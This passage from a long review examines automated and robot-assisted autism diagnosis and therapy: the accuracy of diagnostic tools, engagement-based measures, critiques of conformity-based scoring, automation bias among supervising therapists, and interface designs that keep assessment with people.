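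The results look less impressive when the undecided cases are included. Canvas Dx correctly identified 16 of the 19 autistic children (84%), but correctly ruled out autism in only 4 of the 9 others (44%). An undecided result is not an error and is better than a confident guess, but it leaves the family waiting for a clinician's answer.

In the study by Sohl and colleagues, primary care doctors with training in autism used the device with 80 children. It gave a definite result for 52.5% of them, and every such result matched the doctor's final diagnosis. However, the doctors saw the device's result before making that diagnosis, so the agreement partly reflects its influence on them. Cognoa, which makes the device, sponsored the study. A more convincing benefit was speed. Diagnosis took 39 days on average from enrolment, while waits for a first appointment at nearby specialist centres were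 typically 180 to 264 days. Since these doctors already knew how to diagnose autism, the time saved may come more from avoiding the specialist queue than from the algorithm.

EarliPoint measures where a young child looks while watching videos. *Digital Mental Health* reports a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 80.7% in 475 children, rising to 78.0% and 85.4% in a high-certainty subgroup of 335. The other 140 were not necessarily undecided cases, so these figures can't be used to compare EarliPoint's share of undecided cases with that of Canvas Dx.

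Other eye-tracking studies have produced similar results. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* (2023) covers children aged 16 to 30 months. Specificity fell from 89.9% in the 719 children with whom researchers developed the measure to 82.3% in another 370. Such a drop is common when researchers try a test on new children, and it is a reason to discount unreplicated results.

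*Eye-Tracking Biomarkers and Autism Diagnosis in Primary Care* (Keehn, Monahan and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 77% for eye tracking alone. Combining eye tracking with the primary care practitioner's diagnosis and their certainty in it raised the figures to 91% and 87%.

| Tool | Source | Children | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvas Dx, decided cases only | Resnik and colleagues | 22 of 28 | 94.1% | 80.0% |
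| EarliPoint | *Digital Mental Health* | 475 | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Eye tracking, replication | *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* | 370 | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| Eye tracking alone | Keehn and colleagues | 146 | 78% | 77% |
| Fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, home video | Honarmand and colleagues | 99 | 63.3% | 80.0% |

The best results in these studies come from combining human and machine judgement. Canvas Dx depends on people for its observations, and Keehn and colleagues got better results when they included the practitioner's opinion. A robot that diagnosed children from its own sensors would lack both kinds of human input.

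Averages can also hide poor performance for some groups. Han and colleagues warn that a gaze or facial-expression model trained mainly on boys may miss autistic girls, and that software may misread eye contact or facial expressions that are normal in another culture. In Chen and colleagues' data, only 68 of the 350 autistic participants were female, and results varied much more for girls than for boys. But Han and colleagues also describe a tablet-based screening test with similar sensitivity across sex, race and ethnicity, so such gaps are not inevitable. They add that families and clinicians may find a biased result harder to challenge when it looks objective.

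### Engagement without transfer

Robots often hold autistic children's attention, but even an accurate engagement score may not show whether therapy is working. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether engagement is a sign of successful therapy in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, a study of 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who already had a commercial desktop robot called Qrobot at home. They randomly assigned half the families to keep the robot for eight weeks and half to put it away.

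The children who kept Qrobot liked it, but those without it made more progress with people. Sixteen of the 19 families analysed in the Qrobot group reported using the robot daily or nearly so, and the children rated its ease of use at 98 out of 100 on average.

| Measure | Kept the robot: start → end | Robot removed: start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Social motivation, rated by parents | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
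| Recognising emotions from pictures of eyes, out of 28 | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |
| Anxiety, rated by parents (lower is better) | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |

One father whose family kept the robot said his son answered its questions about emotions correctly but often seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried. In a trial score, his correct answers would have counted as success. By contrast, a mother in the other group said her daughter had covered her with a blanket and told her to rest. The robot did help the children who kept it become less anxious, which may matter a great deal to a family.

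Parents knew whether their child still had the robot, which may have influenced their ratings. This is less of a problem for the emotion test, which the children took themselves. After the robot was removed, 11 of the 18 parents analysed in that group reported more shared activities such as reading and outdoor play, so the extra time with parents could have produced much of the gain.

*Beyond Usability* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the same trial, but some figures conflict. It lists 21 children in the group without the robot instead of 18, and gives that group's final social motivation as 37.2 instead of 41.2. Both reports show a large difference between the groups, but the conflicting figures are a reason not to put much weight on the exact size of that difference.

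Qrobot did not assess the children in this trial, and nobody logged how they used it. If it had measured engagement, its readings would probably have shown the children who kept it doing well. Those readings could help a therapist decide when to take a break, but they would be misleading as a measure of progress.

### Ability or conformity

Autistic people and disability scholars question whether scores of eye contact or imitation measure ability at all. The DREAM ethics white book draws on the social model of disability, which holds that people are disabled largely by barriers in society. On this view, a failed trial shows that the child and the robot did not communicate in the way the designer expected. The designer took non-autistic behaviour as the standard, so the failure is not simply evidence of a deficit in the child.

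The scoring rules in recent systems give this argument some support. ASDchat's sessions test "social rules" partly by checking for off-task behaviour, such as frequently leaving the seat. In one recording, a child kept facing the table when an adult greeted them, and the system counted this as evidence of autism. This may well be a useful diagnostic sign, but a child who listens without looking up may still have understood, and one who leaves the seat may need to move in order to concentrate. A child could therefore score low because of a difference in style, or score high only because they have learned to sit still.

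A child can also raise the score by acting less autistic without becoming more capable. The child with the low, stiff wave succeeded 14 times and scored 9.6. If that child learned to wave in the typical way, the software's sensitivity might rise from 0.60 to 0.85, which would raise the score to 13.1 for the same 14 successes. If the child in Zhang and colleagues' study was holding both hands together to stop the flapping, software that counts repetitive movements would record an improvement but not the effort it took.

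Many autistic people, especially girls and women, hide their autistic behaviour, which researchers call masking or camouflaging. A robot that rewards typical behaviour could encourage masking. A robot that read behaviour more accurately would make the problem worse, because it would praise the child more reliably for conforming. Han and colleagues argue against assuming that more eye contact or less visibly autistic behaviour is desirable. They would judge an intervention by whether it supports communication, autonomy, participation and well-being.

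Rizvi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Robots Ready to Deliver Autism Inclusion?*, object that research on robots for autistic people tends to treat autism as a deficit to correct and gives autistic people too little say. If clinicians' ratings both train the software and set the standard for its accuracy, the views of autistic people have no effect on the result. Even the Qrobot trial is open to this objection, because it counted seeking more company as progress, with no check on whether the children wanted it.

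Clinicians can reasonably reply that some of these skills are useful to the child, whatever other people consider normal. A child who follows a pointing finger can learn which object a word refers to, or notice an approaching car. Imitation helps a child learn to use a spoon or put on a coat. Refusing to teach such skills because non-autistic children have them would also limit the child's choices. The professionals Huijnen and colleagues consulted already fitted their objectives to each child.

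Diagnosis needs some common standard too. Resnik and colleagues work in a clinic where families waited more than a year for an evaluation, and they stress that late diagnosis delays help for young children. One mother in DREAM's interviews could not get support until someone put her son's autism in writing, and hearing that society should change would have helped her little. A clinician can also record that a child seldom makes eye contact as evidence for a diagnosis without making eye contact a goal of therapy.

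This reply is convincing for diagnosis, which aims to recognise a difference so that the child can get support. It is weaker for judging progress, since counting eye contact on a chart implies that more is better unless someone decides otherwise. For imitation, it depends on the purpose of the exercise. The height of the boy's hand may matter if he is meant to copy a movement, but if he is meant to greet his grandmother, a smile, a word or a toy held out to her should count as much as a wave.

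## Whether a supervising therapist really judges

A therapist can be formally in charge of an assessment while doing little of the judging. She can correct a score that software gets wrong, provided she saw what the child did and thinks about the score before it enters the record. In a busy session she may do neither. Under teleoperation, controlling the robot may occupy her so much that she barely watches the child. Under supervised autonomy, she has less to control but may accept the software's scores without checking them.

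### An operator with two things to watch

Adults have operated the humanoid Kaspar in sessions with autistic children for well over a decade. In *Developing Kaspar*, Wood, Zaraki and colleagues (2019) write that operators have to divide their attention between the child and the robot so that the robot responds appropriately. They call the mental workload "very high" and the arrangement unsustainable in the long term, though they cite earlier work for this and did not measure the workload themselves.

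Kaspar's newer games, which teach children that other people see things from a different position, add to the teleoperator's work. In one game, the child shows Kaspar a cube with animal pictures on its sides. The teleoperator has to work out which picture faces the robot and which faces the child, then find the button for a suitable reply. If the child glances at Kaspar's face during that search, the teleoperator will miss the glance, and any score she gives for eye contact will be a guess.

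The Kaspar team had also tried a game with no operator. Nobody could adjust it during play, so it did not suit children who needed more support. The team then built a system in which software recognises the toy or picture and proposes a response. Kaspar acts only after the operator approves the proposal or chooses the alternative on the screen. In DREAM, by contrast, the robot went ahead if the supervisor did nothing.

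The team tried this system at a school with four autistic children, over 11 interactions. Lighting and other conditions in the room caused recognition errors, which a researcher had to override. This shows that a person can catch a machine's mistakes during a session, but these mistakes were easy to catch because any adult can tell which animal a toy is by looking at it. Wood and colleagues don't report how many overrides there were, or any measurement of whether the operator's workload fell.

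### Three experiments with a robot that learns

SPARC, the learning method from the DREAM project, should reduce the supervisor's workload further because the robot learns from the supervisor's corrections. Its developers tested it in three experiments, none of which involved autistic children in therapy.

In *SPARC* (2015), Senft, Baxter and colleagues asked ten people from a robotics research group to supervise a NAO robot. A second NAO played the child, sorting pictures of happy and sad faces on a touchscreen. The supervised robot proposed to prompt the child, praise it, give supportive feedback after a mistake, or wait. The supervisor had three seconds to choose a different action before the robot carried out its proposal. Each person spent ten minutes with a robot that learned from their choices and ten minutes with one that made random proposals.

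| Group | Proposals replaced, first ten minutes | Proposals replaced, second ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning robot first | 31% (learning) | 68% (random) |
| Random robot first | 50% (random) | 46% (learning) |

In the first group, supervisors intervened much less with the learning robot. In the second, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Both groups rated the work as lighter with the learning robot, but the difference was clear only in the second group.

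The results for the random robot also suggest that some supervisors accepted proposals without much judgement. If all four actions were equally likely and a supervisor always wanted one particular action, she would replace three proposals in four. People who started with the random robot replaced only half. They may have found several actions acceptable, but they were also still learning how to play, and someone who does not know the right action has little reason to reject the robot's. Those who had already practised for ten minutes replaced 68% of equally random proposals. How often people intervened therefore seems to have depended on their experience as well as on the quality of the proposals.

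The second experiment, described in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017), had 40 adults teach a simulated robot on a computer to bake a cake. They used both SPARC and a rival method, in which the person mainly rewards or criticises actions after the robot has carried them out. On a standard workload questionnaire, SPARC averaged 8.95 and the rival method 12.9 when used first, and 7.44 and 13.9 when used second. Almost everyone preferred SPARC.

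People evidently find it easier to correct a robot before it acts than to criticise it afterwards. But both robots learned, and participants rated the workload only once for each method, so the experiment does not show that the workload falls as the robot improves.

The researchers also warned that if a supervisor lets a wrong action through because she is not paying attention, the software treats it as approved and becomes more likely to propose it again. She therefore has to stay alert throughout. According to the 2015 paper, SPARC was also expected to reduce the number of interventions but not the attention required. A therapist using it would still have to check every proposal.

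The third experiment, in 2019, involved real children. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues had 75 children aged 8 to 10 play a game about food chains with NAO at two primary schools in Plymouth, England. Children with special educational needs could play too, but the researchers excluded their data. For 25 children, a psychology doctoral student supervised the robot while it learned from her. Another 25 played with the robot acting alone on what it had learned, and the remaining 25 played with a robot that gave no help during the game.

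The researchers expected the supervisor to accept more proposals and intervene less as the robot learned. But the number of proposals she accepted, the number she rejected and the number of actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant over her 25 sessions. She still reported that the work became easier, and the researchers noticed that she could type notes on a laptop while looking at the robot's controls.

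Her diary suggests why the numbers did not change. In the third session, she was cancelling every proposal so that the robot would not carry out unsuitable ones. By the thirteenth, she had noticed that the robot often proposed good actions and that she was "auto-skipping them". Even after many sessions, she tended to refuse proposals she considered valid. She kept control of the robot, but she did so by rejecting proposals without judging them. According to Senft and colleagues, the robot made proposals too often, which sometimes left her no time to evaluate them properly.

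The children's results would not have revealed this, because their average learning gains did not differ meaningfully between conditions (0.11 with the supervised robot, 0.14 with the robot acting alone and 0.12 with the robot that gave no help). The experiment had only one supervisor, and another person might have trusted the robot sooner. In all three experiments, supervisors judged the robot's actions, and none had to check a score.

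### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against one's own judgement. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a therapist sees the boy wave but leaves the score at "failure". In an error of omission, she fails to act because the software did not prompt her, for example by continuing with a tired child because no warning appeared.

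The closest evidence to autism therapy comes from a preprint, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 clinicians read records of real children and said whether they would consider referring each child for an autism evaluation. About half the clinicians had completed their medical training. Each reviewed four cases, two of them with ADIS, a program that underlines descriptions of autistic behaviour and suggests a diagnosis. The researchers deliberately included cases that ADIS got wrong and did not tell the clinicians which ones they were.

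| Clinicians | Correct when ADIS was right | Correct when ADIS was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 68.75% | 0% |
| Training completed | 56.25% | 66.67% |

No trainee reached the right answer when ADIS was wrong. Clinicians' confidence was high whether ADIS was right or wrong, so asking them how sure they were would not have exposed these errors. Across all cases, clinicians were right 57.14% of the time with ADIS and 66.67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

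The 0% figure is based on very little data. Judging from the percentages, clinicians made only ten decisions with a wrong suggestion from ADIS, four by trainees and six by fully trained clinicians. The children ADIS misjudged may also have been harder for trainees to assess than the children it judged correctly. The study is a good reason to test for automation bias among people who assess autistic children, but a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

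Wrong advice had larger effects in a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. To make it credible, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

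Experience also helped in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, which tested medical students and primary care doctors on middle ear infections. Its index of automation bias is above 1 when AI advice tends to mislead people towards the wrong diagnosis. The index was 1.4 for students and fell steadily to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years' experience. The advice still did more good than harm in every group, so automation bias is not a sufficient reason to reject machine advice. It does give reason to doubt that a human supervisor will correct the machine's errors.

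### From case notes to a therapy room

None of these studies measured automation bias in robot-assisted autism therapy, but some of the conditions that encourage it are probably present there. After a long run of correct scores, a therapist has the same reason to relax as the radiologists had after ten correct suggestions. She also has only seconds to check a score while looking after a child. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports particular concern about over-reliance under time pressure or a heavy workload. Inexperience may add to the risk, since the session is often run by a researcher, not a therapist.

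In other respects the therapist is better placed than the clinicians in these experiments. She sees the boy directly, from a different angle than the camera, and may remember how he waved last week. Recognising a wave is also easier than grading a mammogram, so she should catch an obvious scoring error more often than a radiologist catches a wrong rating. But a wave lasts only a couple of seconds, while a mammogram stays on the screen. If she was looking at the tablet when he waved, she has nothing to compare with the machine's score.

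The findings probably apply more directly to progress judgements and diagnosis, which clinicians can make from charts and notes after the session. A clinician who reads a chart of 200 attempts she did not watch is in much the same position as the clinicians who read case notes with ADIS. She has more time than a therapist has during the session, but less independent evidence for judging whether a score is wrong.

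### Skills that go unused

If experience protects people from automation bias, losing skill would weaken supervision. Some of the educators in England feared losing skills to robots, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* lists deskilling among the risks that researchers associate with over-reliance. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns that psychologists who adopt AI recommendations uncritically may become less able to check them. These concerns are plausible, but neither article supports them with measurements of clinicians' skills before and after they began using AI.

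The experiments on automation bias cannot fill this gap, because a clinician who judges a few cases in one study has no time to lose a skill. In a suitable test, therapists would score a set of videos without software before they start using it, and a comparable set, again without it, a year later. Colleagues who continued to score by hand would do the same, so that researchers could separate the effect of the software from other changes over the year.

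Therapists might also lose some skills more than others. A therapist who sits beside the child still practises noticing distress, even if software scores every wave. But she gets less practice at deciding whether a low, late or partly assisted wave meets the rule, and the software most needs checking in those cases. A new therapist who has never scored by hand may never learn to make those decisions.

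### Why an override rate proves little

A clinic could try to show that its therapists really judge by counting how often they override the machine. Suppose the software from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, scores 60 waves, of which 30 are successful. On average it gets 10.5 scores wrong, missing 4.5 successes and passing 6 failures. A therapist who catches half of these errors overrides 5.25 scores, or about 9% of the total.

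A colleague uses a machine that makes half as many errors, and she catches all of them, so she also overrides 5.25 scores out of 60. The clinic would see the same override rate for both therapists, even though the first leaves 5.25 errors in the record and the colleague leaves none.

A therapist could also override scores at the same rate without looking at the child. If she reverses 5.25 of the first machine's scores at random, she will on average correct 0.9 errors and introduce 4.3 new ones.

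| Therapist | Machine's errors in 60 scores | Override rate | Errors left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half the errors | 10.5 | 8.75% | 5.25 |
| Catches every error | 5.25 | 8.75% | 0 |
| Overrides at random | 10.5 | 8.75% | 13.9 |

The general relation is:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

As before, e is the software's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the therapist catches. The new term, f, is the share of correct scores that she changes by mistake. Many combinations of e, c and f produce the same override rate.

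A fall in how often therapists overrule the robot is just as hard to interpret, because the software may have improved or the therapist may have stopped checking. DREAM's design treated each overruling as a warning. That is sensible when the therapist is paying attention, but one who approves everything would never give a warning.

### Inserting known errors

A better test measures c directly. Researchers take attempts that two people have scored identically from video, and change some of the machine's correct scores to wrong ones. They mix these with the other scores and count how many of the inserted errors the therapist corrects. They should also count how many correct scores she changes, since someone who overrides everything would catch every error.

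Dratsch and colleagues used this approach when they gave radiologists 40 suggestions, 12 of them wrong. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* similarly recommends training with simulated cases in which the AI's advice is intentionally wrong.

If a therapist corrects 10 of 20 inserted errors, the best estimate of c is 50%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. If the therapist corrects 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. A clinic would therefore need to collect results over many sessions before judging an individual therapist.

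The test also lets the clinic estimate the machine's error rate, e, from the override rate. If the therapist rarely changes correct scores, e is roughly the override rate divided by c, the share of errors she catches. For the therapist who catches half the errors, this gives 0.0875 / 0.50 = 0.175, or 10.5 wrong scores in 60. For her colleague, who catches them all, it gives 0.0875 / 1 = 0.0875, or 5.25 in 60. The clinic could then compare the two machines' error rates as well as the two therapists' catch rates.

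The inserted errors have to resemble the software's real ones. Marking a child's low wave as a failure is a fair test, but recording a success for a child who sat still is too easy to spot. The inserted errors should also be rare, because a therapist who keeps finding errors will start checking more carefully than usual. She should know that the clinic runs such tests, but not when.

Testing therapists on recordings is safest for children, but it probably overstates how many errors they would catch in a session, because a therapist watching a recording has no child to look after. In a live session, the screen could show a false score while the robot responds to the correct one, and staff could remove the false scores afterwards. The child would then get the right feedback, but the therapist might realise it was a test if the robot praised an attempt that the screen marked as a failure.

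Inserting known errors works only where people agree on the right answer. They can usually agree on whether a child waved if the rule is clear. They may not agree on an interpretation made in the moment, such as what one autistic child's hand-flapping meant, and then there is no known error to insert.

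## How an interface can leave assessment with people

A therapist will catch few scoring errors if the controls keep her looking at a tablet, or if she can correct only the robot's next action. Better design could ease both problems, but every extra button and review screen takes some of her time. Whether people can keep making the assessments themselves without too much extra work depends on such details, and therapists who already operate robots have run into many of them.

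### What therapists do with the controls

Fine Art Miracles, a non-profit organisation, runs eight-week programmes in which a therapist uses a robot to teach social skills. In *Analyzing Teleoperation Interface Usage of Robots in Therapy for Children with Autism*, Elbeleidy, Rosen and colleagues (2021) examined the organisation's logs from programmes with two groups of autistic children aged 6 to 9. In weekly 45-minute sessions, the therapist sat in a circle with the children and made the robot speak through Peerbots, an open-source tablet app. Somebody had to write each sentence beforehand, and each had its own button. The prepared collections contained 512 different sentences, and the session logs contained 486.

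Three people sorted the sentences into five types: building rapport, teaching the lesson, giving feedback, regaining attention, and playing for time when a child said something unexpected. After they clarified the definitions, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.842. Therapists seldom pressed the same button twice in a session, except for feedback and follow-up questions. Feedback made up 18% of the prepared sentences and 15% of those used, and much of it was duplicated, with "great", "good job" and "awesome" as separate buttons.

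Each press of "good job" is a small assessment, because the therapist has heard an answer and judged it good. But the logs contain only the robot's sentences and the time between them. Because they don't record the child's answer, nobody can check later whether the therapist's praise was deserved.

Elbeleidy and colleagues recommended a separate view for each type of sentence, with feedback always within reach, and blanks that a therapist can fill with details such as a child's name. They also wanted the app to suggest the next sentence, such as feedback after a question. This last idea needs care because if "great job" appears at the top of the list, the app has in effect proposed a score, and a hurried therapist may accept it. The app could instead always show praise and "try again" side by side in the same places, which would save the therapist nearly as much searching without favouring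 either answer.

### The work around the session

For *Beyond the Session*, Elbeleidy, Mott and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people in the United States who had used robots with neurodivergent children. Six were credentialed therapists, one was an educator, and two had no such credentials but had long experience of running the same activities. The researchers reached them through a collaborator who builds robots, so the interviewees may have been more favourable to robots than most therapists are.

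The researchers describe therapy as two cycles. In the outer cycle, which takes weeks or months, therapists agree on goals with parents, schools and insurers, and review progress. In the inner cycle, the therapist watches the child and adapts from minute to minute. Robots add work to both. "I actually have to plan even more," one therapist said, because the robot could speak only the sentences she had given it. But the more sentences she prepared, the more buttons she had to search while a child waited for a reply. Several therapists also had to watch the battery, and one kept a button that made the robot say it was taking a nap just before it shut down.

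The therapists were also trying to notice everything that might affect the child, from a flickering light to a quarrel with a sibling. One therapist described a child who had not had a bowel movement for four days and was not sleeping. The therapist was not surprised when a child in that state scratched her instead of identifying an object, which software would have recorded as a wrong answer or no answer.

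To reduce the load, Elbeleidy and colleagues recommended moving demanding tasks out of the session wherever possible, with one screen for writing the robot's content and another for running it. They wanted therapists to be able to override any function of the robot and to read and edit their notes during a session. They also separated documentation (writing down what happened) from evaluation (deciding how good the outcome was). Noting that a boy raised his hand to his chest is documentation, and counting it as a wave is evaluation. In their view, technology may help with documentation, but therapists should do the evaluation without any automated tools.

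The distinction is useful but hard to apply strictly. The researchers acknowledge that therapists often do both at once, and even a note that the boy raised his hand leaves out other things he did. The ban on automated evaluation is also the researchers' own position. The therapists they quote on evaluation discuss insurance reviews, changing goals and the need to measure progress, and none of these remarks rules out having a machine do the first count.

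The interviews also give an idea of how much time therapists have to check the software's scores. One interviewee described two-hour sessions that included 30 minutes of documentation, half at the beginning and half at the end. The researchers add that therapists in the United States are often paid for session hours only. If checking takes longer than the 15 minutes at the end, many therapists would have to do it unpaid, and some would stop checking.

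### Delays, pauses and praise

R2C3 is a tablet interface for QTrobot, originally built for children with handwriting difficulties. *Investigating the Feasibility of a Wizard-of-Oz Robotic Interface* (Bettencourt and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of it in two social skills groups with six autistic children aged 6 to 11. The groups met for half an hour a week over ten weeks. Two adults led the activities while a third, at the back of the room, chose the robot's actions from 120 ready-made behaviours in 33 menus. The robot was active in half the sessions, and in the rest it was "tired" and only blinked. Children initiated social contact about 31% more often when it was active, but responded to others no more often. Researchers made these counts from video, so no software assessed the children.

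Clinicians ran the system without a technician, and it did not break down. However, the robot responded to the operator's commands with a delay, which made its remarks hard to fit into the conversation. Such a delay can affect learning, because praise shows a child which action was right. If the robot says "well done" after a child has lowered his hand and left his chair, he may think the praise was for leaving. R2C3's menus also included remarks about how the child looked at that moment, such as "You look happy" and "You look angry". A remark that was correct when the operator chose it may be wrong by the time the robot speaks.

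The three experimenters gave the design 15 points out of 26 on a standard inventory, with none for personalisation or for adjusting difficulty. Because they had run the system themselves, their criticisms are more convincing than their praise. Therapists could not change the robot's sentences or add new ones, and QTrobot could answer only closed questions, so an adult had to rephrase almost everything the children asked it. Similar rigidity in a scoring rule would be worse, because a therapist who could not give a slow child ten seconds instead of five would have to correct the same error at every attempt.

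Mobirobot, a NAO robot that leads exercises for young patients in Germany, was not designed for autism therapy, but its developers faced some of the same choices. *Interprofessional and Agile Development of Mobirobot* (Dyck, Galetzka and colleagues, 2026) reports that physiotherapists considered it essential to be able to pause, stop and resume the exercises, because the robot could not fully adapt to each patient. In the psychiatric clinic, children with social anxiety responded well to exercising alone with the robot but were uncomfortable with a visible camera, so therapists watched through a window in the door. They could step in if necessary without making the child feel observed, but they could also miss a quiet answer and had no recording to check afterwards.

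Because the NAO robot could not perceive how well a child performed, the developers chose encouragement that did not evaluate the performance, such as "Great that we can do some exercises together!" The robot's speech recognition was too inaccurate to tell whether a child had answered yes or no, so therapists entered the answer by hand. The team later added software that recognises exercise positions from a camera, for use only if the patient agrees, but trained it on recordings of adults. A feasibility study is still under way, so these lessons from development do not yet show that the design works.

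An earlier system, described in *Human-mediated Large Language Models for Robotic Intervention in Children with Autism* (Mishra, Welch and Popa, 2024), left scoring entirely to an adult, even though language models wrote the lesson. The models generated a short social situation, a question about it and three possible answers. An expert approved each set before the robot NAO spoke, and then entered whether the child had answered correctly. NAO praised a correct answer or, after an incorrect one, repeated the question and offered the three answers.

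Four experts tried the system for ten minutes each, with a researcher playing the child. On average they rated their performance at 5.25 out of 7 with the robot and 4.00 without it, and they reported no significant increase in workload. With only four people, the study could easily have missed a real increase. The researcher was also less likely than a child to leave the table or become distressed. The system used GPT-2 and BART, two 2019 language models. With a current model, the situations would probably be better and the expert would not have to reject so many, but she might also start approving them without reading them.

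The operator also needs to see and hear the child well. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026) compared three interfaces for Furhat, a robot head. Five novice operators used them to hold 75 short conversations about ethical dilemmas with 25 adults. The first interface gave the operator a fixed camera view and written transcripts, and the second added live sound. The third used a virtual-reality headset, and the robot reproduced the operator's voice, gaze and facial expressions. The adults preferred the headset version, but it was the most demanding for the operators. The version without live sound led to the longest silences.

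No children took part, and a therapist in the same room can already see and hear the child. The results are more relevant to an operator next door, who would need live sound to respond promptly. A headset showing the view from the robot's camera might help her judge whether the child is looking at the robot. But if the scoring software used the same camera, she would no longer have a separate view to help her notice the software's mistakes.

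### Seven design choices

These systems, and the ways supervision can fail, suggest seven choices that could help people keep control of assessment. Some are already used in sessions with autistic children, while the case for others is inferred from different settings.

| Design choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Record without interpreting | In use: Peerbots logs from sessions with autistic children |
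| Have the therapist score first | Inferred from experiments on automation bias |
| Show the clip behind a score | People already score robot sessions from video; attaching clips to machine scores is an inference |
| Show uncertainty and let the software abstain | Inferred from Canvas Dx, which can return an undetermined result |
| Make scores as easy to correct as actions | Supervisors already override robot actions in autism therapy; doing the same for scores is an inference |
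| Log who decided | Recommended by researchers after interviews with robot operators |
| Let carers see and contest the record | Shared notes recommended after the same interviews; contesting a score is an inference |

A design choice can be in use without being effective. For example, the 2021 analysis of Peerbots logs did not test whether keeping the logs led to better assessments.

### Recording without interpreting

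The most cautious option is to have software record events and let people interpret them. In *Robot Teleoperation Interfaces for Customized Therapy for Autistic Children*, Elbeleidy, Jadhav and colleagues proposed two additions to Peerbots that follow this approach. During a session, a sidebar would show the therapist earlier notes about the child. Afterwards, a report would list everything the robot had said and show which remarks came before the longest pauses. The designs were preliminary, and the researchers planned experiments to test whether such reports help therapists evaluate a child.

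Pauses illustrate why interpretation should wait. If twelve seconds pass after a question, the child may have been thinking or may not have understood, or the therapist may have been searching for a button. She can often remember the reason if the report lists the pause without interpreting it, but if the software labels it "low engagement", she may never ask what caused it.

People can misread even a plain record. The proposed report includes a chart of proficiency levels, which therapists assign to the robot's sentences in advance. The chart shows how advanced the material was, but a parent could easily mistake it for the child's level. Similarly, the chart of emotions counts the robot's expressions, not the child's. Clearer labels would fix this with little effort.

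The larger drawback is that someone still has to judge every attempt. A person also cannot make sense of raw measurements in bulk, and DREAM's equipment would have produced 45,000 sets of readings in half an hour. A practical compromise would be for the interface to reduce each attempt to a description a therapist can check, such as "hand reached chest height four seconds after the cue", and leave the pass or fail for the therapist to fill in.

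### Scoring before seeing the machine's score

If automation bias makes people accept the software's score once they have seen it, the simplest remedy is to hide that score until they have given their own. The therapist taps "yes" or "no" after each wave, the software scores the same wave separately, and the interface later shows her the waves they scored differently.

Take the software from the earlier example, which gets 10.5 of 60 scores wrong. If a therapist sees its scores first and catches half the errors, 5.25 remain. Now suppose she scores first and makes mistakes on 10% of attempts, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. They will then disagree on:

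60 × (0.175 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.825) = 14.4 attempts

If she settles all of these correctly from video, the only errors left are the ones both she and the software made, about one in total (60 × 0.175 × 0.10). Watching 14 ten-second clips takes less than two and a half minutes.

This result depends heavily on the therapist's mistakes being unrelated to the software's. In the worst case, the software would also misread all six attempts that she scored wrongly, and nobody would review them because the two scores would agree. That would leave six errors, slightly more than the 5.25 left when she sees the software's scores first. Shared mistakes are quite likely when a wave is partial, late or hidden from both the therapist and the camera. A clinic could detect some of them by also reviewing a few attempts on which the scores agree.

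Scoring first also takes attention during the session. Sixty taps are a lot for someone who is also teaching, and she may miss something each time she looks at the tablet. Large buttons in fixed positions would help, as would a small clicker she can use without looking down. If this is still too much, she could score every third attempt and let the software score the rest. Her scores would still show how accurate the software is for that child, but any software errors on the attempts she skipped would remain uncorrected.

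This order is much easier to follow for progress judgements and diagnosis, because the clinician can write down her own conclusion before opening the software's without keeping a child waiting. If the doctors who used Canvas Dx in primary care had recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing its result, the study could have shown how often the device changed their diagnosis.

### The clip behind a score

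When each score comes with a short clip, a therapist who was looking elsewhere can check the score against it. R2C3's sessions used three cameras so that each child was visible from a good angle.

A clinic would not have time to review every clip. Watching sixty ten-second clips takes ten minutes, most of the 15 minutes one interviewee had for all her paperwork at the end of a session. The interface should therefore select the clips most likely to change the record: disagreements, attempts the therapist missed, and attempts on which the software was unsure.

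The clip also has to show the right moment from a useful angle. ASDchat often gave the wrong time for the behaviour it cited. Finding the right moment is easier in a robot session, because the software has the time of the robot's cue and can start the clip there. But if the clip comes from the same camera that led to the software's error, the boy's hand may be missing from the clip too, so at least one other camera should cover the child.

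Children may object to cameras, as Mobirobot's patients did, and clips of a distressed child are sensitive even if only the clinic sees them. The clinic could reduce these concerns by deleting most clips once the therapist has confirmed the scores. It would then have less evidence if a parent questioned a score months later, so it should agree with families at the start how long to keep the clips.

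### Uncertainty and the right to abstain

Classifiers such as DREAM's already produce a probability for each behaviour. If an interface records only "wave", a highly probable classification looks the same as a guess. The interface could also record the probability, and leave the score blank when the probability is too low.

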